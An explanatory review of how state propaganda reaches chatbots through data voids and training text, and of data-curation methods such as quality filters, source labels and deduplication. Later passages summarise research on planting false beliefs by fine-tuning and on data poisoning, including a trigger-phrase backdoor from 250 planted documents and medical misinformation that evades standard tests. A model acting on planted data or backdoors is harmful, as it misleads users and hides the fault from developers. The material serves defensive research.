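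Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 citations appeared in answers to NewsGuard's questions or to narrow questions modelled on Pravda stories, such as claims about particular biological laboratories. Questions about broad falsehoods that the press had already debunked produced none. They argue that successful grooming would have affected answers to every kind of question.

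This is good evidence that the network can't easily outweigh good reporting, but weaker evidence that its volume doesn't matter. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Pravda copies stories whether or not Western media cover them, so it doesn't appear to target voids. But a network that publishes about 10,000 articles a day will fill many voids without targeting them. The citations also show only that a search found the articles, not whether planted text had changed a model during training, though *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the model's developers removed the network's sites from their training text as a precaution.

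The network can also reach chatbots through more respectable sources. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Pravda sites cited on Wikipedia and in Community Notes, the corrections that users add to posts on X. A learner who trusts Wikipedia may believe a Pravda story without seeing where it came from.

### Audits in 2026

More recent tests still give very different rates. In August 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reported an experiment with NewsGuard in which popular chatbots rejected most false stories spread by foreign states. The AI summaries shown above search results rejected fewer, but still a majority.

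The Demos study of the Foundation to Battle Injustice was less encouraging. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that researchers took 50 claims from the Foundation's articles, including one that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers into meat products, and asked five models about them in English, French and German. About 52% of the answers rejected the claims in some way, while 16.6% endorsed them or treated the Foundation's reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. Some of the models were small or old, and OpenAI said that its model was now retired and had never been the public version of ChatGPT.

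The highest rates come from questions about data voids. For GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media hardly covered. Both models repeated the claim in about 70% of 128 answers. Claude presented it as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all answers), and Mistral in 48% (about 34% of all answers). GDI deliberately chose subjects with little other coverage, so these rates don't show that chatbots had become worse since 2025. They do support the data-void explanation and suggest that the problem is serious where voids exist.

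One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Mistral once answered yes without any warning, although over eight attempts its answers ranged from that to finding no evidence. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. GDI also gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, which removed almost all of them from the search results, but Claude agreed with the claims about as often as before. That test covered only 34 answers. NewsGuard had predicted in 2025 that blocking Pravda's sites would leave the same stories available from the outlets it copies.

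A false story often creates its own data void, because newspapers seldom report that a village was not captured. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that Russia has taken Volnoye or not. The ministry would always announce a real capture, but would also claim a capture 50% of the time when there had been none, so its statement alone should raise the reader's credence to 0.67. If independent observers would have reported a real capture 90% of the time and never report a false one, their silence should then lower it to 0.17. If they watch the area less closely and would have reported a real capture only 20% of the time, their silence should lower it only to 0.62. The reader therefore needs to know both how often the ministry lies and how closely others were watching.

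## Do language models learn in training which sources to believe?

A chatbot that repeats a propagandist's story may have learned it in training. According to *The SMeL Test* (2025), developers pretrain models on documents in no particular order and with no record of their origin, so a model has to tell sources apart mainly by style. Some experiments have added web addresses to the documents, including those in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025).

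### Prediction and belief

Pretraining reduces a model's average loss, which for each word is −log₂ p bits if the model gave that word a probability of p.

Suppose half the documents about a bridge come from the council, which writes "open" 90% of the time, and half come from a forum, whose members write "open" 10% of the time. A model that can't distinguish the sources does best by giving "open" a probability of 50%, for an average loss of 1 bit. A model that distinguishes them by style can give "open" a probability of 90% in council documents and 10% in forum posts, which reduces its average loss to 0.47 bits. The saving is the same whether the bridge is open or closed. Training therefore rewards the model for learning what each source tends to write, even if it learns nothing about which source is right.

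For this reason, some researchers describe pretraining as learning to simulate speakers. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses the word "persona" for the traits, values and style that stay the same across one speaker's documents. A model that infers the persona can better predict the rest of the text, for example by continuing a flat-earth post with more flat-earth claims.

In the experiments below, a model counts as believing a claim to the extent that it treats the claim as true across many tasks, including tasks that don't mention the claim.

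### Why true answers can win anyway

Wrong answers to a problem tend to differ from one another. Suppose half the training examples give the correct answer and the other half are spread evenly over 12 different wrong answers. A model that reproduces these frequencies will give the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer about 4%. Its most probable answer will be correct, even though it doesn't weight answers by whether they are true.

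Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training does more than reproduce frequencies. Krestnikov trained small models on 5,000 mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, then calculated the correct solution's share of the total probability that a model gave to the correct solution and every possible mistake. If a model only matched the frequencies, that share would be 50%.

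When the mistakes were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a 59% share, while smaller models showed no preference for it. When a single false rule produced all the mistakes on each type of problem, the correct solution's share was 43% to 49% at every model size, and close to 50% when the right and wrong solutions were equally long. In larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters, the share fell from 55% to 43% when the models could learn which mistake to expect.

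Krestnikov suspected that models prefer truth because it is easier to compress, but two experiments designed to show this failed to do so. Models also shifted away from one consistent false rule and towards the truth, for reasons that remain unclear. These were small models trained on artificial mathematics, so we can infer little about the web from the percentages. But the results suggest that training may filter out some scattered errors while leaving a consistent falsehood largely intact, which would favour an organised propagandist over many people making unrelated mistakes.

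### Clusters of truthful speakers

True statements can also help a model predict other true statements, because the same speakers often make them. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that models group speakers with shared features into personas and use these to distinguish true statements from false ones. For example, people who write like encyclopedia authors are usually right, so a model could learn to predict true statements from anyone who writes that way, even on a new subject. They found support for this in language models and in an artificial setting. However, a model that relied on style would also treat a false claim in encyclopedic prose as likely to be true.

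Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, showed that a model can learn to track truth without help from style. Their artificial text consisted of pairs of statements, such as one giving the capital of France and another giving Churchill's nationality. In a proportion ρ of the pairs, both answers were correct, and in the rest both were random. If there are very many possible answers, a model that works out from the first answer which kind of pair it is reading saves

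H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits when it predicts the second. That is 1 bit if half the pairs are correct but only 0.08 bits if 99% are. Even at 99%, a model with a single layer learned to do it. It memorised the correct answers within about 1,000 training steps, but took about 7,500 to start separating true statements from false ones. After a false statement, it then became less confident in the answer it had memorised.

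The "correct" answer in this experiment was the one that appeared most often with each subject. The model had no other way to tell what was true, so it would have treated a widespread falsehood the same way.

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles. Events that annotators had marked as certainly false appeared together in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak evidence that unreliable statements cluster together, because the labels record whether an event took place, not whether the article was accurate. An accurate report that a strike did not happen would count as "false".

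The test of Llama 3 8B, a model trained on ordinary text, is more convincing. The model gave a correct answer 4.55 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. It had evidently learned that false statements tend to follow other false statements. It could still produce false statements, because imitating an unreliable speaker well includes reproducing that speaker's errors.

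According to *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), recent research suggests that models have a range of internal signals for truth, some general and some specific to a subject, rather than a single one. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found signals for four persona traits within the first 0.22% of the pretraining of OLMo-3, a full-scale language model. These signals largely kept their influence on the model's behaviour after post-training. One theory is that post-training builds a chatbot's assistant persona from fragments of many speakers. If so, the assistant's truthfulness would depend partly on which speakers those were.

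### Learning to trust a tag

None of this shows that a model learns more from a source because the source has been reliable. The first direct evidence of this came from *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024; results first released in 2023).

The researchers fine-tuned Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced most of the names with random aliases, so the model might be asked what "xyz" did for a living. Separate training examples defined the aliases, for instance by linking "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two tags, random six-character strings that acted as the names of two sources.

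In the first stage, the model trained on definitions and on questions with their answers. For about 1,000 people, the definitions had the first tag and matched the answers. For example, "xyz" was defined as Cleopatra, and the answers described xyz as a queen. For another 1,000, the definitions had the second tag and did not match the answers, so an alias might be defined as Socrates when the answers described someone else. Believing a definition therefore helped the model predict the answers only if the definition had the first tag.

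In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. All of these definitions were correct, but the model saw no questions about them, so it could not reduce its loss by learning more from definitions with one tag than from those with the other. When later asked about the new people, the model answered better if the definition had carried the previously reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant across 20 runs, and it was larger when the questions just asked who an alias was.

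A tag's reputation could even outweigh contrary evidence. In one variation, 5% of the reliable tag's definitions in the first stage were wrong, and 5% of the unreliable tag's were correct. The model absorbed the reliable tag's wrong definitions more than the unreliable tag's correct ones, although question-answer pairs in its training text contradicted the wrong ones.

Several conditions affected the result:

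- **Model size.** The effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with size. Larger models also know more about famous people, which they need in order to notice that a definition doesn't fit.
- **Batch size.** The effect weakened as the researchers averaged more examples into each training step, and practically disappeared when each step used nearly all the data. But the model also learned less overall, so the cause is uncertain.
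- **Word order.** When the questions asked who an alias was, the effect appeared only if the person's name came last in the definition. This fits an earlier finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

The researchers also tried a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked directly who the aliases were, the model did better on definitions marked with this new tag than on those marked with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this, and when they combined the two training stages, the model did better with the reliable tag. Perhaps the first stage made the model learn less from both familiar tags, especially the unreliable one. If so, it learned more to distrust the unreliable source than to trust the reliable one.

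Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared how definitions and their matching questions and answers changed the model's parameters in training. The two changes were more similar in direction when the definition had the reliable tag. This may explain why learning the definition also helped the model answer the questions, but they did not establish what caused the similarity.

The effect also appeared in other language models, a small language model trained from scratch, and an image-recognition system. All of these experiments used toy data, in which a tag identified the source of every definition. Real sources rarely provide such a clear and consistent signal.

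Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used text much closer to what is found on the web. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbooks, each time all supporting the same false claim, for example that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. In one test, they rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable fictional ones or none. This made no difference to how strongly the model believed the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

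This is compatible with the experiment with tags, because all 40,000 documents agreed, which may have left little for credibility to add. It suggests that a respected name has little effect in training when a claim is repeated so often.

### How deeply a planted claim takes hold

Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false claims, one at a time, and tested whether the models merely repeated them. A model that had learned a false baking temperature also used it when writing software for a smart oven and when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. It usually kept the claim when the researchers told it that its recent training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles, and also when another model argued with it for four turns. Giving the reasoning model Qwen3-32B more time to think made almost no difference.

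Models held implausible claims less firmly. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability that the original model gave to a false claim was a good predictor of how firmly training would plant it. In this respect the models resembled a Bayesian learner, who needs more evidence for a claim with a low prior. Across models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger ones believed the planted claims at least as strongly as smaller ones.

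These experiments used large, modern models, but half of the fine-tuning documents supported a single claim. In ordinary pretraining, a single claim makes up far less of the text and usually appears alongside conflicting claims.

### How often a claim must appear

Slocum and colleagues' models usually began to believe a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Invented facts that contradict nothing may need fewer appearances. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes adding such facts to the pretraining text of models with 360 million parameters. The models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 appearances of a fact and levelled off at around 1,000. The two studies used different models and tests, so their numbers are only roughly comparable. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that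 in real pretraining text, too, a fact's frequency strongly predicts whether a model can recall it.

Slocum and colleagues also found that, for plausible claims, they could use far fewer different documents and repeat them more often without weakening the model's belief. A learner who kept track of where reports came from would not have counted the repeats as further evidence.

Slocum and colleagues found that, with the total number of documents fixed, a wider range of documents hardly changed models' answers to direct questions about a claim but greatly increased the claim's influence on indirect tasks, where models had to apply it. This may help explain why Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found a large gap between what models answered and what they did.

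Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false statements built from templates, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each false capital. In direct comparisons of the true and false capitals, the models preferred the false one at least 95% of the time. The models then answered yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was among four listed cities, and a fixed rule used seven answers to choose one of eight cities. The rule chose the false capital only 2 to 14 percentage points more often after training on false statements than after training on true ones.

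The rule could correct one wrong answer, so it hid some of the effect of false training. But even on single questions that separated the two capitals, the smallest model favoured the false one only 42% of the time after false training, compared with about 28% after truthful training. False training also led to other wrong choices, as Gemma 2 9B's overall accuracy fell from 88% to 62% although it chose the false capital only 10 percentage points more often.

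Further training on true statements did not always repair this. In one set of Qwen runs where false statements had replaced the true ones, the models preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons after correction, but chose the right city only 11% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Models not trained on the false statements scored 88% after the same correction. The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared beside true ones, as is more usual on the web.

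Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation from Facebook. During Australia's bushfires in January 2020, police in New South Wales reported legal action against 183 people, 24 of whom faced charges over deliberately lit fires. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from such posts, which made up less than 2% of the training text, and asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. In 15 of 36 answers, the model wrote that police had arrested people for arson, compared with three after training on corrected posts and one after training on neutral text. Eight of the 15 left out the figure of 183, so a check for that number would have missed them.

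### Documents labelled as false

A person told that an article is false will usually not take it as evidence for its claims. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document, stating that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A second version of the notice also identified the false parts. Both versions weakened belief in the most implausible claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others. A notice calling the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan" did no better. The model could easily recognise the documents as untrustworthy when asked, so it could have used the warning in training but apparently did not.

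Training may explain this, because the model still has to predict every word below the notice, and the parameter changes that make those words more probable may also make the claim more probable elsewhere. Krasheninnikov and colleagues saw something similar when they used "is" and "is not" as tags. The model's answers reflected the "is" statements more than the "is not" statements when it was asked directly who an alias was, but not when it was asked about details such as the person's country.

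An instruction to pretend was much better than a warning at keeping a model from believing a false claim. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that opened with an instruction to pretend that the claim was true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer believed the claim. The same approach worked less well in ordinary documents. Slocum and colleagues think the model learned the claim as part of a role, separate from what it treats as true.

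*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes including fact-checked falsehoods in fine-tuning, at 5% to 10% of the text, with each one labelled as false and paired with a correction. The results above show that labels alone can't be relied on to stop a model from believing falsehoods. Adding corrections might work, but a developer would need to test whether the model had learned to reject the falsehoods.

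## How should the sources in training data be selected and weighted?

The curator who assembles a model's training text is also a learner, with far more witnesses than the newcomer at the bridge. Most curators start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's collection of web pages. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), the collection holds more than 300 billion pages and gains 3 to 5 billion a month. Nobody can check more than a tiny fraction of the claims on those pages. *CRED-1* (2026) merged two public lists of low-credibility websites, and the combined list covered only 2,672 sites.

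A curator could ask a language model to rate sources, but the model may have no information about some of them. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) describes how Llama 3.3 gave gooddaytemple.com a low rating because it could find no information about the site. Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that rates news sources, also rated the site low. But a lack of information would count equally against any honest site that is new or obscure.

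Some selection also happens before the curator begins. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Common Crawl is not a random sample of the internet, since it grew from a list of addresses that people contributed in 2008. It also leaves out pages that require a login, which excludes much of social media. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris et al., 2026) notes that no filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched.

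### Four things to do with a source

The curator can discard a source, reduce its share of the text, label it, or leave it alone. Suppose again that half the documents about a bridge come from the council, which writes "open" 90% of the time, and half from a forum, whose members write "open" 10% of the time. Suppose also that the model reproduces the frequencies in its training text, and that someone asks about the bridge in words that don't resemble either source.

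| Choice | Forum's share of the text | Probability the model gives to "open" |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the forum alone | 50% | 50% |
| Reduce its share | 10% | 82% |
| Discard it | 0% | 90% |
| Keep it with a label | 50% | 90% after the council's label, 10% after the forum's, 50% after neither |

Discarding the forum gives the best result if the bridge is open and the worst if it is closed. A curator who is 80% confident that it is open should want the model to give "open" an 80% probability, which requires a forum share of 12.5%. Reducing a source's share therefore suits a curator who is unsure about the source. But the curator sets one share for everything the forum says, including on subjects its members know better than the council does. A share also can't fall below zero, so this method can't use an anti-reliable source as evidence for the opposite of what it says.

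Labelling training data by source lets the model retain both the council's version and the forum's, so a user can later ask for either. It doesn't determine which version the model should rely on when the user doesn't specify a source.

### How quality classifiers work

Curators mostly judge documents one at a time, and they select for quality because they can't check whether each document is true. For GPT-2, in 2019, OpenAI collected web pages linked from Reddit posts that had enough votes. It used the votes as a substitute for checking the pages, though people also vote for posts they find funny. For GPT-3, a year later, OpenAI trained a program to pick out web pages that resembled a collection it considered good. Meta did something similar for its first Llama models, using Wikipedia as the good example.

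Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe how such a classifier works:

1. The curator gathers a small reference set of good documents and a sample of ordinary web pages.
2. Another program turns each document into a list of numbers that summarises its content and style.
3. The classifier learns to tell the two groups apart from these numbers.
4. It then scores every web page by how likely the page is to belong to the reference set, and the curator keeps the top-scoring fraction.

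If the two groups are the same size, an ideal classifier gives a document the score

r / (r + 1),

where r is how many times more common such documents are in the reference set than on the web. A kind of document that makes up 1% of the reference set and 0.1% of the web scores 0.91. One that makes up 5% of both scores only 0.5, although it is more typical of the reference set. The quantity r is a likelihood ratio, like those for the witnesses to the lottery. But it measures the evidence that a document came from the reference set, and the curator also needs to know whether what it says is true.

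Many recent pipelines use a language model to grade pages instead. For the open dataset FineWeb-Edu, Llama 3 70B graded more than 400,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for their educational value. The curators trained a much smaller classifier to imitate these grades, used it to score the remaining pages, and kept those that scored at least 3. The smaller classifier saves a lot of computing. *MiniCPM4* (2025) estimates that a classifier based on a language model would need about 6,000 hours on graphics processors to score 15 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that models read). A simpler classifier could do it in under 1,000 hours on one ordinary server.

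Filtering improves models on standard tests. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters and found that, for most reference sets, accuracy on school science questions rose as they kept a smaller, higher-scoring fraction of the web. Yet the same models often became worse at predicting the reference set. This is because the formula gives high scores only to documents that are both like the reference set and unlike the ordinary web, so documents in the reference set that look like ordinary web pages score badly.

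The researchers also built a reference set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on this set scored 50.1%, while a model trained on web pages that a classifier chose by comparing them with the set scored 53.8%. The researchers conclude that filters help mainly by removing bad text, and advise curators against trying to isolate a tiny "golden" subset.

### Truth, style or educational tone?

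Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether writing style affects the scores. They had Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. Average scores rose on all three classifiers, from 1.19 to 1.49 on FineWeb-Edu's and from about 1.2 to 1.6 on the other two. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of the pages rose from a score of 2 or less to one high enough for inclusion in the training text. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas.

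Clear writing can make a page more educational, so some of this rise may be deserved. But clear writing doesn't make a page's claims more accurate, and the classifiers would do little to filter out propaganda written in the style of an encyclopedia.

The language model that supplies the grades seems to be part of the problem. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked students to grade 100 pages by the same written criteria, and the students' grades averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

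Nait Saada and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They scrambled the words in varying proportions of documents and found that models trained on cleaner text were mostly better even at predicting the more scrambled text. Training on pages with high classifier scores generally didn't give models a similar advantage in predicting low-scoring pages, which suggests that the scores mostly reflect style or subject rather than quality in this sense.

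A classifier can also have high overall accuracy yet miss every good page when most pages are poor. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) compared three classifiers for Arabic text with human judgments. On one set of pages, two of them were highly accurate overall but correctly identified none of the good pages.

*Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, states that what the filters score as quality does not correspond to telling the truth or winning a Pulitzer Prize. Scores may still correlate somewhat with accuracy, since people who write carefully often check their facts. But better test results don't show that a filter selects true statements, because the usual tests cover science and common sense, on which most educational pages agree, and seldom cover matters on which well-written sources contradict each other.

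### Whose writing the filters remove

A reference set also reflects whose writing the curator considers good. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) applied a replica of GPT-3's filter to articles from American high-school newspapers. The filter favoured articles from schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024). The comparison is fair because all the writers were students doing the same kind of writing.

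Cruder filters can do more damage. The developers of C4, a widely used set of web text, removed pages that contained words on a blocklist. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that this removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. A program trained on tweets assigned the dialect labels, so the figures are approximate, but labeling errors are unlikely to explain such large differences.

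A filter that keeps people who write alike is unfair to the writers it excludes, and it also loses evidence. People in a remote county may be the only witnesses to what happened there. Sources that share a background also tend to share mistakes, so the filter may lower the effective number of sources even while it raises their average accuracy.

Another reason to keep some bad text is that it may make a model easier to correct after training. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes models trained with varying amounts of toxic text. Those trained on more of it produced more toxic text at first, but methods for correcting this afterwards worked better on them. They had apparently learned to represent toxicity more distinctly, which made it easier to suppress. The benefit seemed to reverse beyond a certain amount of toxic text.

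Extending this result to falsehoods would be risky, because toxicity is usually visible in the wording, while a false statement can look exactly like a true one. Models also tend to absorb false claims even from documents that carry explicit warnings. Still, the result gives curators a reason to test what happens when they remove a kind of text instead of assuming that the model will improve.

### Changing the shares

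Curators can also change the shares of training text that come from each kind of source, called mixture weights. Web pages don't come sorted by kind, so *Organize the Web* (2025) sorts them into human-readable domains whose shares a curator can then adjust. It uses 24 topics and 24 formats, which gives 576 combinations, such as news articles about health.

Weighting sources by category is a crude way to account for reliability, because a careful health reporter and a careless one get the same weight, but it does make the curator's choices visible. A quality filter also changes the mixture, whether or not anyone intends it. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that FineWeb-Edu's usual cut-off strongly favoured some subjects, including science, over others.

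Curators can use the same score to discard documents and to weight the ones they keep. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a set of English and French models, describes removing low-scoring documents and then using the scores to decide how often the model would see the rest. If the score favours a polished style, a polished falsehood is more likely to be kept and will then be shown to the model more often. A curator might do better with estimates of accuracy, like those Google's researchers calculated for websites in 2015.

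### Labels in the training text

Most curators strip a document's web address before training, so the model has to infer the source. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) tested the effect of source labels by training small models (up to about half a billion parameters) on invented biographies. One eighth of the text described people whose details each appeared 100 times, and the rest was "junk" about 100 million other people, who appeared rarely if at all.

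Junk in the training data reduced the amount of useful knowledge a model could store by a factor of up to 20. Putting a special marker before each useful biography cut the loss to a factor of 2, even though nobody told the models what the marker meant. When each marked biography appeared 300 times, the model stored as much as it would have from 100 appearances without any junk.

Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that adding a domain name such as wikipedia.org to real pages would also help models find the good sources. But they made up both the useful text and the junk in their experiments, so neither was truer than the other. The useful biographies were the ones that were repeated, so the models learned where to find facts that would come up again. By that measure, a popular conspiracy site would also count as a good source, because its claims are repeated often.

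*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* tested a method called MeCo on real web text. For the first 90% of training, each document came after its website's domain name. The last 10% had no domain names, so that the model would also work without them. The method helped at all four model sizes tested, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% over ten tests, compared with 55.7% for a model trained without domain names, which needed 240 billion tokens to do as well.

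One of the ten tests, TruthfulQA, covers common misconceptions. With the names, the model's score on it rose from 35.2% to 38.5%, but longer training alone raised it to 37.8%, and each figure comes from a single training run. This is weak evidence that the names made the model more truthful.

Replacing every name with a random string worked just as well as using the real ones. The model therefore needed only a label showing which documents belonged together, even if the label didn't identify their source as an encyclopedia or a university. The labels might have helped it learn more from the better sources, or only helped it organise the training text. The experiments don't distinguish these possibilities.

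The names did give users some control over the model's answers after training. When the researchers put the address of Fact Monster, a trivia website, before common-sense questions, the model answered 60.9% of them correctly. With the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, it answered 53.6% correctly. Even an invented address, factquizmaster.com, could improve answers.

In later experiments, the benefit depended on whether the prompt included worked examples. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters and put full web addresses before 90% of documents throughout training. With five worked examples in the prompt, the model did as well after 60 billion tokens as a model trained without addresses did after 100 billion. Without examples, the final scores were almost the same (46.9% and 46.7%). The researchers could not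 reproduce MeCo's improvement, perhaps because they used different data and tests.

They also found no benefit from labels giving a rounded quality score or a broad topic. A second study, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), showed that much finer quality scores speed up training about as much as web addresses do, but that giving the model both has no further benefit in the end. Labels seem to help when they divide documents into many small groups.

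Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, offer an explanation for the role of long prompts. They trained models on text from artificial grammars, with or without labels identifying the grammar. Given an unlabelled prompt of five symbols, a model trained without labels continued it grammatically 81% of the time, while a model trained with complete labels never did. With 25 symbols, the rates were 82% and 83%. The second model had seen labels on about half of its training text, and it was worse at inferring the source from a few symbols.

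*Steerable by Design* (2026) sets out why the guess matters. Without a label, a model predicts the next word by adding up, over all possible sources,

P(word given source and text so far) × P(source given text so far).

A model may expect the word "open" with 90% probability if it is reading the council and 10% if it is reading the forum. If the text so far makes it 80% sure that it is reading the council, it should give "open" a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. A forum member can make the model more sure by imitating the council's style. If the text is labeled with its source, the model doesn't have to guess the source from the style. A web address is harder to fake than a style because the crawler records where it found the page, although anyone may be able to post on a respected site that accepts contributions.

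Labels are now used beyond small experiments. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a large model whose weights anyone can download, was trained with the content type, language, domain and source written before each text. For news, *MAPLE* (2026) found a modest but consistent benefit from keeping information about where a text came from, and most of that benefit probably came from the web address. Labels take little work to add and preserve information that a curator would otherwise throw away. They help a model tell sources apart, which it must do before it can learn which to trust.

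### Removing copies

Common Crawl contains many duplicated pages. Deduplication removes identical or nearly identical documents, and some curators have used it instead of a quality filter. It prevents copies of a report from being counted as additional testimony. Suppose a thousand pages reproduce a bus driver's report that the bridge is closed, and one page carries a cyclist's report that it is open. A model that matched these frequencies would give "closed" a probability of 99.9%. With one copy of each report, it would give 50%, which is reasonable if the two are equally reliable.

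But the method compares wording, and the curator needs to know where each report came from. Suppose five people visit the bridge separately, each of them right 80% of the time, and all post "The bridge is closed." A reader with a prior of 0.2 who knew the posts were independent should have a credence of 0.996 that the bridge is closed. If the curator treats the posts as copies and keeps one, that post supports a credence of only 0.5. The method would also keep five rewritten versions of the driver's report, although they all come from one observation.

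Repetition also affects whether a model remembers something. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Widely known facts should survive deduplication because they appear in many different documents, but a fact that appears only in identical notices may not survive.

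Copies may not crowd out other knowledge. In another of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, seven eighths of the text repeated the biographies of just 1,000 people, and the models learned the other biographies as well as they would have without the repeated text. On this evidence, the main reason to remove copies, apart from the training they waste, is that they make a claim look better supported than it is.

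### Small sources and planted text

A few documents can change how a model behaves, so small sources are not necessarily safe to leave unchecked. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included a few planted documents. The models learned from these documents to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in their input.

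In all four sizes of model, 250 planted documents were enough to produce the planted behaviour, while 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, and the planted documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text, but this didn't weaken the effect. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar planted behaviour.

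Anthropic notes that the study covered only simple, low-stakes behaviours. The figure of 250 also doesn't show how many documents it would take to make a model believe a falsehood. Nothing else in the training text covered how to respond to the phrase, so nothing contradicted the planted documents, just as nothing contradicts a propagandist's story in a data void. It would presumably take many more documents to make a model believe a claim that thousands of others contradict.

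In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a popular training set with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to repeat medical errors, but they did as well on standard medical tests as models trained on the clean text, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the poisoning. Checking the models' answers against a structured database of medical knowledge caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

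Text that makes up only one token in 100,000 of the whole training set can still be a large part of the training data on a narrow subject. If accurate text about a drug made up 0.002% of a training set and misinformation about it made up another 0.001%, a third of the text about that drug would be misinformation. A curator should therefore look at a source's share of the text on each subject as well as its share of the whole.

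These results also limit what the curator's other choices can achieve. If the number of planted documents matters more than their share of the training data, keeping only half of a site that contains 600 of them still leaves 300. Discarding every small site would remove them, but would also remove many independent sources. A quality filter might miss them if they were well written.

### Text written by models

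Curators increasingly add text written by language models. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) compared two ways of improving a collection of computer programs. Scoring the programs with a model and removing the worst raised scores on coding tests by less than one point. Rewriting the programs with a model took 22% more computing but raised scores much more. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a pipeline for German web text in which a model rewrites pages that score just below the standard for good educational material.

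Rewriting programs is safer than rewriting most prose, because a curator can run a program to see whether it works. When a model rewrites an account of a battle, it may improve the style but introduce a wrong date, and a classifier that rewards style will score the new version higher than the original.

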